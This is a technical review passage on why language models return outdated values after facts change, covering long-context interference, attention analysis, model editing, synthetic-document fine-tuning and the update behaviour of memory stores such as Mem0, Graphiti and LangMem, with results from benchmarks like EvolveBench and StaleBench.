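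The number of variables cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun also used 46 and still found recent values at low loads. The opening block is a more likely cause. A model that loses track of 46 variables could copy the first values from that block, which it could not do with either of the other prompts. The models also differ. Chattaraj and Raj combined errors from 54 models, including some with incomplete results. Average accuracy was 94% at three values per variable, so a few weak models may have produced most of the errors.

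The results are easier to reconcile when there are many updates. An average position near the middle could mean that errors are spread evenly or that some cluster at the start and others at the end. In CICM, the share of old-value errors that returned the most recent old value fell from 100% with two old values to 81% with four and 44% with eight. Random choice among eight would give 12.5%, so the preference for the most recent old value weakened but remained.

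In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models three values of one variable, separated by filler text, and asked for the first. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right less than 10% of the time, which the researchers attributed to a bias towards recent values. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, by contrast, models did better on first values.

None of these studies varied the layout and the number of variables separately on the same models, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown. Whether an old value is repeated may matter more than its age. When a CICM dialogue mentioned an old value again, that value made up at least 94.5% of the old-value answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On election night, a model could keep answering with the 21:00 call for A simply because so many later articles mention it.

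### Long logs and frontier models

Guo and colleagues found a task that newer models failed. An invented warehouse has 16 slots, each holding one parcel. A log lists 2,048 operations, many of which rotate the parcels among two, three or four slots. Operations that are aborted or take place in a test environment change nothing. The model has to say which parcel ends up in a given slot. A second version applies the same rules to software releases.

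| Model | Full log | Final contents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Claude failed to finish nine answers within the 128,000-token limit, and these counted as failures. It was right in 18 of the 31 answers it completed. The models worked without tools, although a short program could follow the log exactly. The study has no results on these logs for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

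This test measures accuracy over a long calculation more than it measures interference. In one failure, Claude traced a parcel backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next one. A model that follows each move correctly 99.7% of the time will get through 250 moves without an error only 47% of the time. In all 13 of its wrong answers, Claude named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence that old values compete with new ones, because 16 parcels moved through 16 slots hundreds of times, so almost any wrong answer would be a parcel that had been there before.

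A smaller comparison came closer to testing corrections, using logs in which some operations were marked as pending and took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Claude Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 of these logs right, compared with 16 of 17 when each change appeared on the line where it took effect. With so few logs, the difference could be due to chance.

Models had much less trouble with ordinary planning when requirements were revised. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each booked venues or scheduled meetings from histories of 24 or 96 instructions, some of which replaced or withdrew earlier ones. They chose the best available option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were unusable or unfinished, not plans based on old requirements.

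### The current value is still readable inside the model

A model might return an old value because it has lost the current one, or because it has both and selects the wrong one. Researchers need access to a model's weights to investigate this, so the evidence comes from small open models.

Guo and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a model's activations. The probe took the activations from just before the model answered and assigned a probability to each of the 21 preferences in the dialogues. The researchers tested it only on dialogues not used in its training.

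When the model answered with an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3.2% to 6.4%. Adjusted for prompt length, the probe's probability for the current value was about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the information was slightly weaker but still present.

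Karim and colleagues found something similar in a task with two variables. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe identified the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. But when they increased the filler text from 256 to 512 tokens, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%, so the model may also lose some of the information at longer distances.

A probe can show that information is available without showing that the model uses it. The probe is also trained to find the current value in dialogues with a similar structure, whereas the model has to work from the question alone. The results do rule out the simplest explanation, that the current value has disappeared by the time the model answers.

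### How old values can win the competition for attention

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. In each head, the token being processed has a query and every earlier token has a key, both of which are lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the higher its attention score. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and the head takes in information from each token in proportion to its share:

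share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

If the current value's score is 2 points higher than each old value's, its weight is e², or about 7.4, times that of a single old value. With k old values, its share of their combined weight is 7.4 / (7.4 + k), if we ignore the rest of the prompt.

| Old values | Share of the current value | Share of each old value | Share of all old values together |
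|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 8 | 48% | 6.5% | 52% |
| 64 | 10% | 1.4% | 90% |

The current value's score is the same in every row, but its share falls because it competes with more old values. Its lead would have to grow from 2 to about 6.2 for the current value to keep an 88% share against 64 old values.

Guo and colleagues use this arithmetic in a single-layer mathematical model that returns each value with a probability equal to its attention share. In their experiments, however, the language models always chose the most probable next token. The current value would then be chosen in every row of the table, because its 10% share is still larger than an old value's 1.4%. For a language model to fail, an old value must sometimes score at least as high as the current one. This becomes more likely as the number of old values grows, because any of them could score that high.

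Measurements in Pythia-160M, a very small model, fit this account. In one important attention head, the current value scored 1.70 points above the strongest old value when the model answered correctly, and 0.26 points below it when the model gave an old value.

The value closest to the question does not always get a high score either. Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so the match between them can rise and fall with distance. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a single rotation that repeats every 10 tokens. If the current value is 1 token from the question and an old value is 5 tokens away, the current value is favoured by about 6 to 1. Moving both values 5 tokens further back reverses the odds, even though their order is the same. Real models combine many rotations and can learn to follow order, but rotation alone does not ensure that the latest value scores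 highest.

### What the attention measurements and replacements show

The researchers then measured what share of the attention on old and current values went to the old ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model wrongly answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 1.2 points and may have been due to chance, even though Llama made the same kind of error.

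Guo and colleagues also compared dialogues that contained conflicting updates with dialogues of the same length that did not. In all five models with reliable comparisons, conflicting updates drew attention towards old values, even when the answer was right. They call this shift attention drift. It is common, but often too weak to change the answer.

To test cause and effect, the researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and made a matching version of each in which the earlier assignments belonged to variables with other names. The earlier values stayed in place but no longer competed with the correct one, and Qwen answered correctly. They then ran each failed prompt again, replacing one part of the computation with the same part from the successful run.

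They measured the effect by the gap g between the model's scores for the current answer and the old one:

recovery = 100 × (g after replacement − g in the failed run) / (g in the successful run − g in the failed run)

A recovery of 100% restores the successful run's gap, and a negative recovery moves the model further towards the old answer.

| Part replaced | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
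| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Attention keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Attention key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Attention query at the end of the prompt | 11.2% |

The old assignments' keys therefore caused much of the problem. Replacing the current assignment's key worsened performance, so that key was not too weak. In Pythia-160M, removing the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of errors on new examples, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected 9%.

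Text after the update also matters. In Pythia, the researchers replaced the latest assignment's attention key with one from a successful run. This corrected 93% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came in between.

Other work suggests why the competition between old and new values lasts until the question is asked. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied prompts in which two boxes swap contents, such as a rabbit in box R and a sock in box S. Four Gemma and Llama models appeared to keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when the question came, rather than update the pairings right after the swap. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared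 with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. If models handle overwritten facts in a similar way, the old values remain, and the model has to select between old and new each time it is asked.

### Redirecting attention to the current value

Guo and colleagues also changed the attention scores while the model was running, without retraining it. In selected heads, they added β to the scores of the current value and subtracted β from those of the old values. This multiplies the odds in favour of the current value by e^(2β). In the example with 64 old values, β = 2 would raise the current value's share from 10% to 86%.

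The researchers adjusted β for each prompt in five models and used a fixed β in the other two. The table gives accuracy on 960 dialogues that they had not used to choose the heads or settings. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and stated the current value in a sentence before the question.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Sentence inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
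| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The models kept at least 98% of the answers that were originally right. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy, so the gains came from favouring the current value. These gains do not prove that attention caused every original error. The treatment worked well on Llama even though its attention had differed little between right and wrong answers.

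The method depends on a parser, a program that finds the current and old values in the text. It is given the possible variables and values in advance, along with the phrases that the dialogues use for updates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the parser could answer the question by itself. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be made to use a current value that the parser has already identified.

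Restating the right value close to the question has the same limitation. Karim and colleagues did this every 128 tokens in their two-variable task, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. *Learning to Forget* (2026) notes that standard attention cannot suppress selected old entries, and proposes to remedy this with a memory-consolidation step modelled on sleep.

A parser for news would have to recognise corrections in any wording and judge whether to trust them. It would also need a current value to direct attention to, but the articles do not yet contain one when the agency withdraws its count at 22:30.

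## Facts that changed after training

A model asked who won the invented election, with no articles in its prompt, can answer only from its weights. The weights don't contain separate copies of the 21:00 articles and the official count, so the model can't compare their times as it could if both were in the prompt. It may have learned both results without learning which replaced the other.

### How superseded reports end up in the weights

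Pretraining treats all documents alike, whatever their dates. Suppose that at 21:00 on election night news articles report that A has won, but the official count later shows that B did. The early articles train a model to continue "The winner is" with "A", and the later ones with "B". The training procedure doesn't mark the later articles as replacing the earlier ones, so the model can learn that only from the text itself, for example from dates, a correction notice or a later account of the whole evening. If two hundred websites copied the early report and only forty carried the official count, the training data also contains more examples of the wrong answer.

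*LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts through the pretraining text of small models, found that the models recall a fact better when it appears more often. But later in training, they forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

Early reports of medical research accumulate copies in training text. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses 512 questions on which a later review of the evidence changed the verdict, for instance from "not enough information" to "supported". In OLMo 2's public training text, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers.

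The study shows that early reports have more copies, but not that the copies cause outdated answers. There were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would give the outdated one a third of the time. OLMo 2, the model whose training text is known to favour older reviews, also gave the fewest outdated verdicts of the eight models.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remember both versions when sources disagree, in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions, each with at least two published answers. One question is how many members of a firefighting crew died in the Yarnell Hill Fire, which different sources put at 18 or 19. They gave 32 models no documents and asked for every value the models could recall. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all the published answers 52% of the time and only some of them 45% of the time.

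The researchers also counted how many documents in a collection of web text supported each answer. Models were 14 percentage points more likely to leave an answer out when the more common answer had one standard deviation more support, and 15 points more likely to give both when the less common answer had more support. This fits the idea that wider repetition of one account makes models leave out the other, although the models' actual training text may differ from this collection.

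ElephantBench offers only indirect evidence about superseded reports, because it doesn't mark either of a question's two answers as later or correct. In many questions neither answer replaced the other. For example, the death tolls of 50 million and more than 100 million for the 1918 influenza are rival estimates, and 30 of the 32 models gave both. The closest case is a vote in New Zealand's parliament, where one report gave 78 votes in favour and a later one gave the corrected figure of 80. None of the 32 models gave both figures. The scoring doesn't distinguish models that gave only 80 from those that gave only 78, so it can't show how many gave the outdated figure.

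A model's facts may also date from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters by asking about the latest occurrence of each of 18 recurring events. Naming Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for example, implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. No model's answers pointed to a single year. The date a model's training data ended is therefore a poor guide to how old any particular answer is.

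### Tests of whether a model knows the current answer

Researchers have built a series of question sets for facts that change:

- TempLAMA, from 2021, has fill-in-the-blank statements about a given year, such as which club a footballer played for in 2012. It measures whether a model connects a fact with the right year.
- StreamingQA, from 2022, has dated questions about 14 years of news articles. It measures how well models take in new articles and keep what they learned from old ones.
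- RealTime QA, also from 2022, used new questions about the news every week, to measure whether systems could answer about events after their training.
- FreshQA, from 2023, combines facts that never change, change slowly or change fast with questions that have false premises. It measures whether answers are up to date.

Such tests quickly become outdated. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that the change from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak soon entered the training text of newer models, so it no longer tests whether they can take in new information.

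Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, tested 15 models from 2024 or earlier on ten tasks. The questions cover countries, companies, athletes and organisations, with facts correct to the end of 2024. These are the percentages of exactly right answers for four of the models:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact for a date | 72 | 67 | 55 | 48 |
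| Recall a fact for a period | 76 | 74 | 61 | 57 |
| Answer about the past despite a passage with the current fact | 57 | 61 | 27 | 10 |
| Answer about the present despite a passage with an outdated fact | 62 | 60 | 39 | 43 |
| Answer "unknown" for a date before the records begin | 98 | 77 | 97 | 22 |
| Answer "unknown" for a date in 2050 | 99 | 79 | 84 | 96 |
| Interpret an explicit date | 80 | 73 | 69 | 64 |
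| Interpret a date implied by another event | 75 | 71 | 55 | 50 |
| Put two events in order | 95 | 90 | 97 | 94 |
| Work out who held a post a given number of days later | 45 | 31 | 30 | 28 |

GPT-4o had the highest published average, 79.4%. That average leaves out the last task, and including it gives 75.9%.

The task with an outdated passage most resembles a chatbot retrieving a superseded report. The question is about who held a post on December 31, 2024, but the passage describes an earlier holder. The highest score was GPT-4o's 62%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 22%. Some of these errors occurred because the model's training data ended before the appointment, not because of the passage.

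Zhu and colleagues asked five models the same questions with and without the passages. Outdated passages lowered scores by 18% on average, and passages with a fact from after the date in question lowered them by 48%. They conclude that models detect outdated text more easily than text from the future. Another possible reason for the difference is that the models knew fewer of the current answers without passages, so their scores on those questions had less room to fall.

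Dates in the passage helped the models answer questions about the past. When the researchers removed the dates from passages containing the current fact, GPT-4o wrongly gave that fact as the answer 40% of the time, up from 15%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share rose from 64% to 88%. A retrieval system that strips dates from articles could therefore cause many more of these errors.

### Reasoning from a new fact in the prompt

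In EvolveBench's outdated-passage task, the model is given a passage that is wrong for the date in question and should answer from its weights instead. In TRACK, a benchmark from January 2026, the prompt corrects facts that are wrong in the model's weights. A model that always copied from the prompt would fail the first test but have an advantage in the second.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, wrote 500 questions each about Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. One example is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. They first tested the model ten times on each fact a question requires, and counted the fact as known if the model's most frequent answer was right. They then asked the full question, once with no help and once with the missing facts in the prompt. A strict score required the right final answer and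 an explanation consistent with every necessary fact.

These are strict scores for four of the models, in per cent, without and with the missing facts:

| Model | Wikipedia | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

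The Wikipedia questions are the most relevant here because many of their facts changed after the models were trained. In mathematics, a "conflict" only means that the model got an intermediate step wrong.

Feng and colleagues conclude that giving a model updated facts can make it perform worse than giving it none, but their results support this only for some ways of supplying the facts. When they added the missing facts to the prompt, no score fell by more than the margin of error. MeLLo, a method that stores facts outside the prompt and splits each question into parts, caused clear declines. It lowered Llama 3.2 11B's strict score in mathematics from 34.8% to 20.3%.

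When the prompt included the facts, switching on thinking lowered Qwen3-1.7B's strict score in mathematics from 48.3% to 7.1% but raised its share of correct final answers from 58.6% to 75.6%. The strict score fell because the model's explanations covered fewer of the required steps, so the drop is weak evidence of whether the model accepted the new facts.

The researchers also mixed in missing facts from other questions. With the facts from 500 questions in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's score on Wikipedia questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2% and Qwen3-8B's fell from 77.7% to 51.5%, though both still scored well above their results without any facts. GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8%. The extra facts were irrelevant to the question, so this test measures how well a model finds the right update among many, not how it handles several changes to one story.

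One of the two causes of failure that Feng and colleagues separate is that the model doesn't adopt the new fact. If the prompt names Keir Starmer as prime minister but the model reasons from Rishi Sunak, it will probably also get the spouse and the spouse's birthplace wrong. Across the three subjects, a model's reasoning first went wrong at 8% to 15% of the necessary facts, and another 8% to 32% were missing or wrong after such an error. A model that uses a stale fact can still reach the right answer by luck, for example if both prime ministers' spouses were born in the same place.

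A model can also adopt every fact and still reason badly. On the programming questions, o4-mini's reasoning was consistent with all the necessary facts 77% of the time, but it did both this and produced a working program only 41% of the time. This gap probably reflects the difficulty of programming more than trouble with new information, since GPT-4.1 mini had a similar gap, 72% against 36%, when the prompt contained no new facts.

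This study tested only models with at most 11 billion parameters and small commercial models, so it has no results for the frontier models of late 2026.

### Editing a fact and checking what follows from it

Adding a new fact to the prompt leaves the old one in the model's weights. Model editing tries to change the weights so that the new fact replaces the old one. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit also changes the conclusions that depend on the edited fact.

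Researchers built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on sentences about it. In this world, some facts make others more likely. For instance, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

The researchers compared the edited model with an ideal Bayesian agent that counts sentences. For occupations, the agent uses this rule:

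P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The agent treats each edit as evidence of a stated strength, either 1,000 extra sentences or just enough to make the new fact 95% likely. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a certain university, and 60% of that university's students become politicians. The probability that this person is a politician is then at least 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%.

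One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. The same thing happened in nearly every case where an edit should have changed another fact about the same person or thing:

| Question | Agreement with the ideal agent before the edit | After the edit |
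|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact as the edited one, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The same kind of fact as the dependent one, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits did not affect other subjects, so they caused little over-retraction, but the belief inertia was almost complete. The model also failed to accept the new statement when the sentence ended in "is true". Its outputs violated basic rules of probability even before the edits, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

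The standard is also unusual because the ideal agent infers occupation only from the school and ignores sentences that directly state what a person does. That is correct in this artificial world, where the researchers generated occupations from schools. For a real person, many reports that she works as a producer should outweigh the news that she went to a different university, so a model that kept "producer" would be right.

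### Training on documents that assume the new fact

Later work has had more success by training on many different texts about a fact instead of editing a single statement. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and researchers then train the model being updated on them, much as in pretraining.

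In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After learning that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the model used the new temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. When the researchers used AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights directly, the model usually failed to apply the facts in such tasks. When they stated the fact in the prompt, the model did apply it, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it.

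Training worked less well for implausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Models were also trained on false claims about recent events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, which contradicted reports in the original training text. The new training usually overrode such reports, so developers could probably install a real correction in the same way.

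The persistence that Slocum and colleagues count as success could be a problem for news. Their models defended the trained facts when challenged, so a model trained on the 21:00 call for A might also resist the official count. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more flexible method, which trains a model to accept whatever facts appear in a tagged part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting. The model gave up the facts more easily under challenge than models trained on each fact separately, which may be an advantage when a story is still developing.

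Synthetic documents also have drawbacks. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists damage to a model's other abilities, less consistent preferences, and easily detectable traces in its activations.

Zheng and colleagues trained models on synthetic news articles and pairs of better and worse answers. The worse answers included outdated values, invented ones and needless refusals. They invented events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and elections, so that their test would not become outdated. After training on 542 such facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for the best method that only put facts in the prompt. The trained models did much better on questions about an event's consequences but worse on exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Giving them ten retrieved facts as well removed that weakness. Most of the facts were new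 and did not replace earlier ones, so the result is stronger evidence about adding knowledge than about revising superseded reports.

A smaller experiment in the same study did replace facts, and it showed that training on corrections alone can cause severe over-retraction. Training Llama 3.1 8B only on 100 changed facts lowered its accuracy on questions that the changes should not affect from 54% to 10%. Adding examples of unaffected facts to the training raised that accuracy to 52%, and the model still answered 77% of new questions about the changes correctly.

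Even after training changes a model's answer to a question, the model may still accept the old answer as correct. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them further with different answers. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they often confirmed both the old one and the new one. The training text included no statement that the old answers were wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

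Davidson and colleagues found a weaker version of this in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using weekly music charts. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. Some of this difference may be ordinary confusion between similar weeks, since songs often stay near the same position.

One remedy is to teach the model the old fact together with the period when it held. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) did this by continuing pretraining on both old and new facts, then training the model to prefer factually correct answers. On questions about an earlier period, the score rose from 0.78 after the first stage to 0.95 after the second, while direct weight editing reached at most 0.30. Most of the answer pairs in the second stage differed only in style, and a standard version of preference training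 weakened facts the model had just learned, leaving its overall score lower than after the first stage alone.

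## Memory systems that keep both the old fact and the new one

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and keep new facts in an external store. Correcting a fact then only requires changing a database entry, but a program has to recognise which one. Chat assistants use such stores mainly to remember things about their users, so much of the research concerns people's homes, jobs and habits.

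### How a memory store works

A store that followed the invented election would work in five steps:

1. **Write.** A language model reads the 21:00 article and extracts short statements, such as "A won the election".
2. **Match.** When the official count arrives at 23:40, the program looks for stored statements about the same fact.
3. **Replace.** If it finds one, it either overwrites the old statement or marks it invalid and keeps it. If it finds none, it adds "B won the election" as a separate entry.
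4. **Retrieve.** When someone asks who won, the program searches the store and copies the best few results into the prompt.
5. **Answer.** A model reads those results and replies.

Mem0, a widely used memory system, uses a language model to update its memories after each pair of messages (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). The model extracts new facts using the latest messages and a summary of the conversation. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update a memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. A second version stores facts as links between people, places and things, and marks outdated links invalid without deleting them.

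Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep's memory product, also invalidates old links. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that Graphiti separates the time when something was true from the time when the system recorded it. *ElephantBroker* (2026) lists the four dates this requires: when the system created and retired the record, and when the fact began and stopped being true. A system with these dates can look up where a user lived in February even if the user has since moved, an example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

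The search in the fourth step usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If q is the question's list and s is a stored statement's, their similarity is

similarity = (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)

This formula has no term for time. Suppose a store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later year, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and someone asks which team Sagan plays for now. Both statements match the question's name and topic and differ only in the team, which the question doesn't mention, so minor details of wording determine which one ranks higher. The word "now" doesn't help, because neither statement includes a date.

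### LongMemEval's update questions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. Some test whether the assistant notices that something in the user's life has changed and answers with the latest information. Others test whether it can recall facts, combine information from several conversations, reason about dates, or admit that the user never mentioned something.

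Human experts wrote the questions and the statements needed to answer them. A model then simulated a conversation around each statement, in which the user mentioned the information only in passing. For example, the user might ask about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The researchers hid these conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens.

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT's memory feature, using much shorter histories. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history, but only 58% when it relied on ChatGPT's memory. They found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as a conversation continued. These scores combine all kinds of questions, so they don't show how often outdated facts caused the errors. OpenAI has since replaced that memory system.

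### StaleBench: finding the current version

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests outdated facts separately from other memory problems. It uses 892 real facts from TempLAMA, such as athletes' teams and politicians' offices, each of which changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. The statements enter the store in chronological order, with the year recorded separately from the text. Each fact then has one question about its current value, meaning its value in the final year of the data.

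Murshed used 424 facts to choose settings and tested on the other 468. Contamination here means that the top five results include both the current version of a fact and a superseded one.

| Method | Current version first | Stale version first | Contamination | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Similarity search, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% | 995 |
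| Overwriting, facts matched by similarity | 85.9% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 513 |
| Overwriting, facts matched by name | 97.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 467 |

The apparent near-complete success of sorting by date depends on the facts having few versions. About 90% of them had only two, so the top two results usually included both. On the 45 facts with three or more versions, date sorting put the current one first only 53% of the time. A news story that editors correct several times in an evening would be more like those 45.

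Date sorting also changes only the order of the results, so old versions remain among them. To measure their effect, Murshed had two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, answer the questions using the top five results. Two of the methods provide an especially clean comparison. Both identify the person or organisation named in the question and rank its entries by date, so they returned the same statement first for all 468 questions, but one keeps every old version and the other overwrites them.

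| Method | Current version first | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity search, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Identify the name, keep old versions | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Identify the name, overwrite old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

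Without dates, keeping the old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5, even though the top result was always the same. A developer who checked only the top result would have rated the two methods equal.

Without dates, nothing in the text showed which statement was newer, so the models' errors were not failures of reasoning. Even a stronger model would have had to rely on the order of the statements. Qwen apparently favoured statements later in the list, which led it to the wrong answers. When Murshed reversed the order, date sorting went from 22.9 points worse than plain similarity search to 13.9 points better. Once the prompt included the years, the gap between the two methods disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM. EvolveBench similarly found that models made more errors when passages lacked dates. Keeping the date attached to each retrieved statement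 is therefore a very easy remedy, as long as the date is right.

### Recognising that two statements concern the same fact

Matching by name worked so well in the first table because every statement used the full name. Real texts use a full name once and then shorten it. Murshed therefore ran a harder version in which later statements used short forms where possible, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. These are the shares of questions for which the current version came first:

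| How the store recognises the same fact | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling match | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of full names and short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Approximate spelling match, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
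| List of full names and short forms, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Perfect matching of statements | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even with perfect matching of statements, the program reached only 82.7% with short forms of names, because it still searched for the answer by similarity. If the only remaining entry contains "Ebrard" and the question contains "Marcelo Ebrard", the search may miss it. Identifying the name in the question as well avoids this and needs no further data.

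GLM-4.6 did worse than the simple spelling match, mostly because it treated versions of one fact as separate facts. It received four candidates for each new statement, and these included the right one 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short forms. But the comparison was somewhat unfair because GLM had no list of names to consult.

Matching names to such a list by spelling also can't connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. Murshed found that expanding the list from 468 names to 2,995 widened the gap between spelling matching and perfect matching from 11.3 to 28.6 points. News articles also use descriptions such as "the winner" or "the president-elect", which the benchmark doesn't include. If the store doesn't link "the president-elect" in one article to A, the entry about A's cabinet may remain after the correction.

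### Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem in use

Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 of the facts, with Qwen2.5-14B giving the final answers. Qwen2.5-14B also managed the store for Mem0 and Graphiti. For LangMem, another open-source memory system, the table shows results with each of two models managing the store.

| System | Current value first | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short forms |
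|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.0% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | 83.3% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 61.3% | 41.3% |

The older version of Mem0 follows the loop that Chhikara and colleagues describe. In version 2.0.11, the normal way of storing information only adds memories. It turned 329 statements into 857 memories, while the older version produced 238. The older version's advantage was still modest, partly because Qwen often marked a memory as updated without changing its text.

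The older version of Mem0 had a different problem when GLM-4.6 replaced Qwen. Mem0's standard instructions are to extract facts about the user, and GLM applied them so literally that it extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements. An assistant that used those instructions to follow the news could store almost no news.

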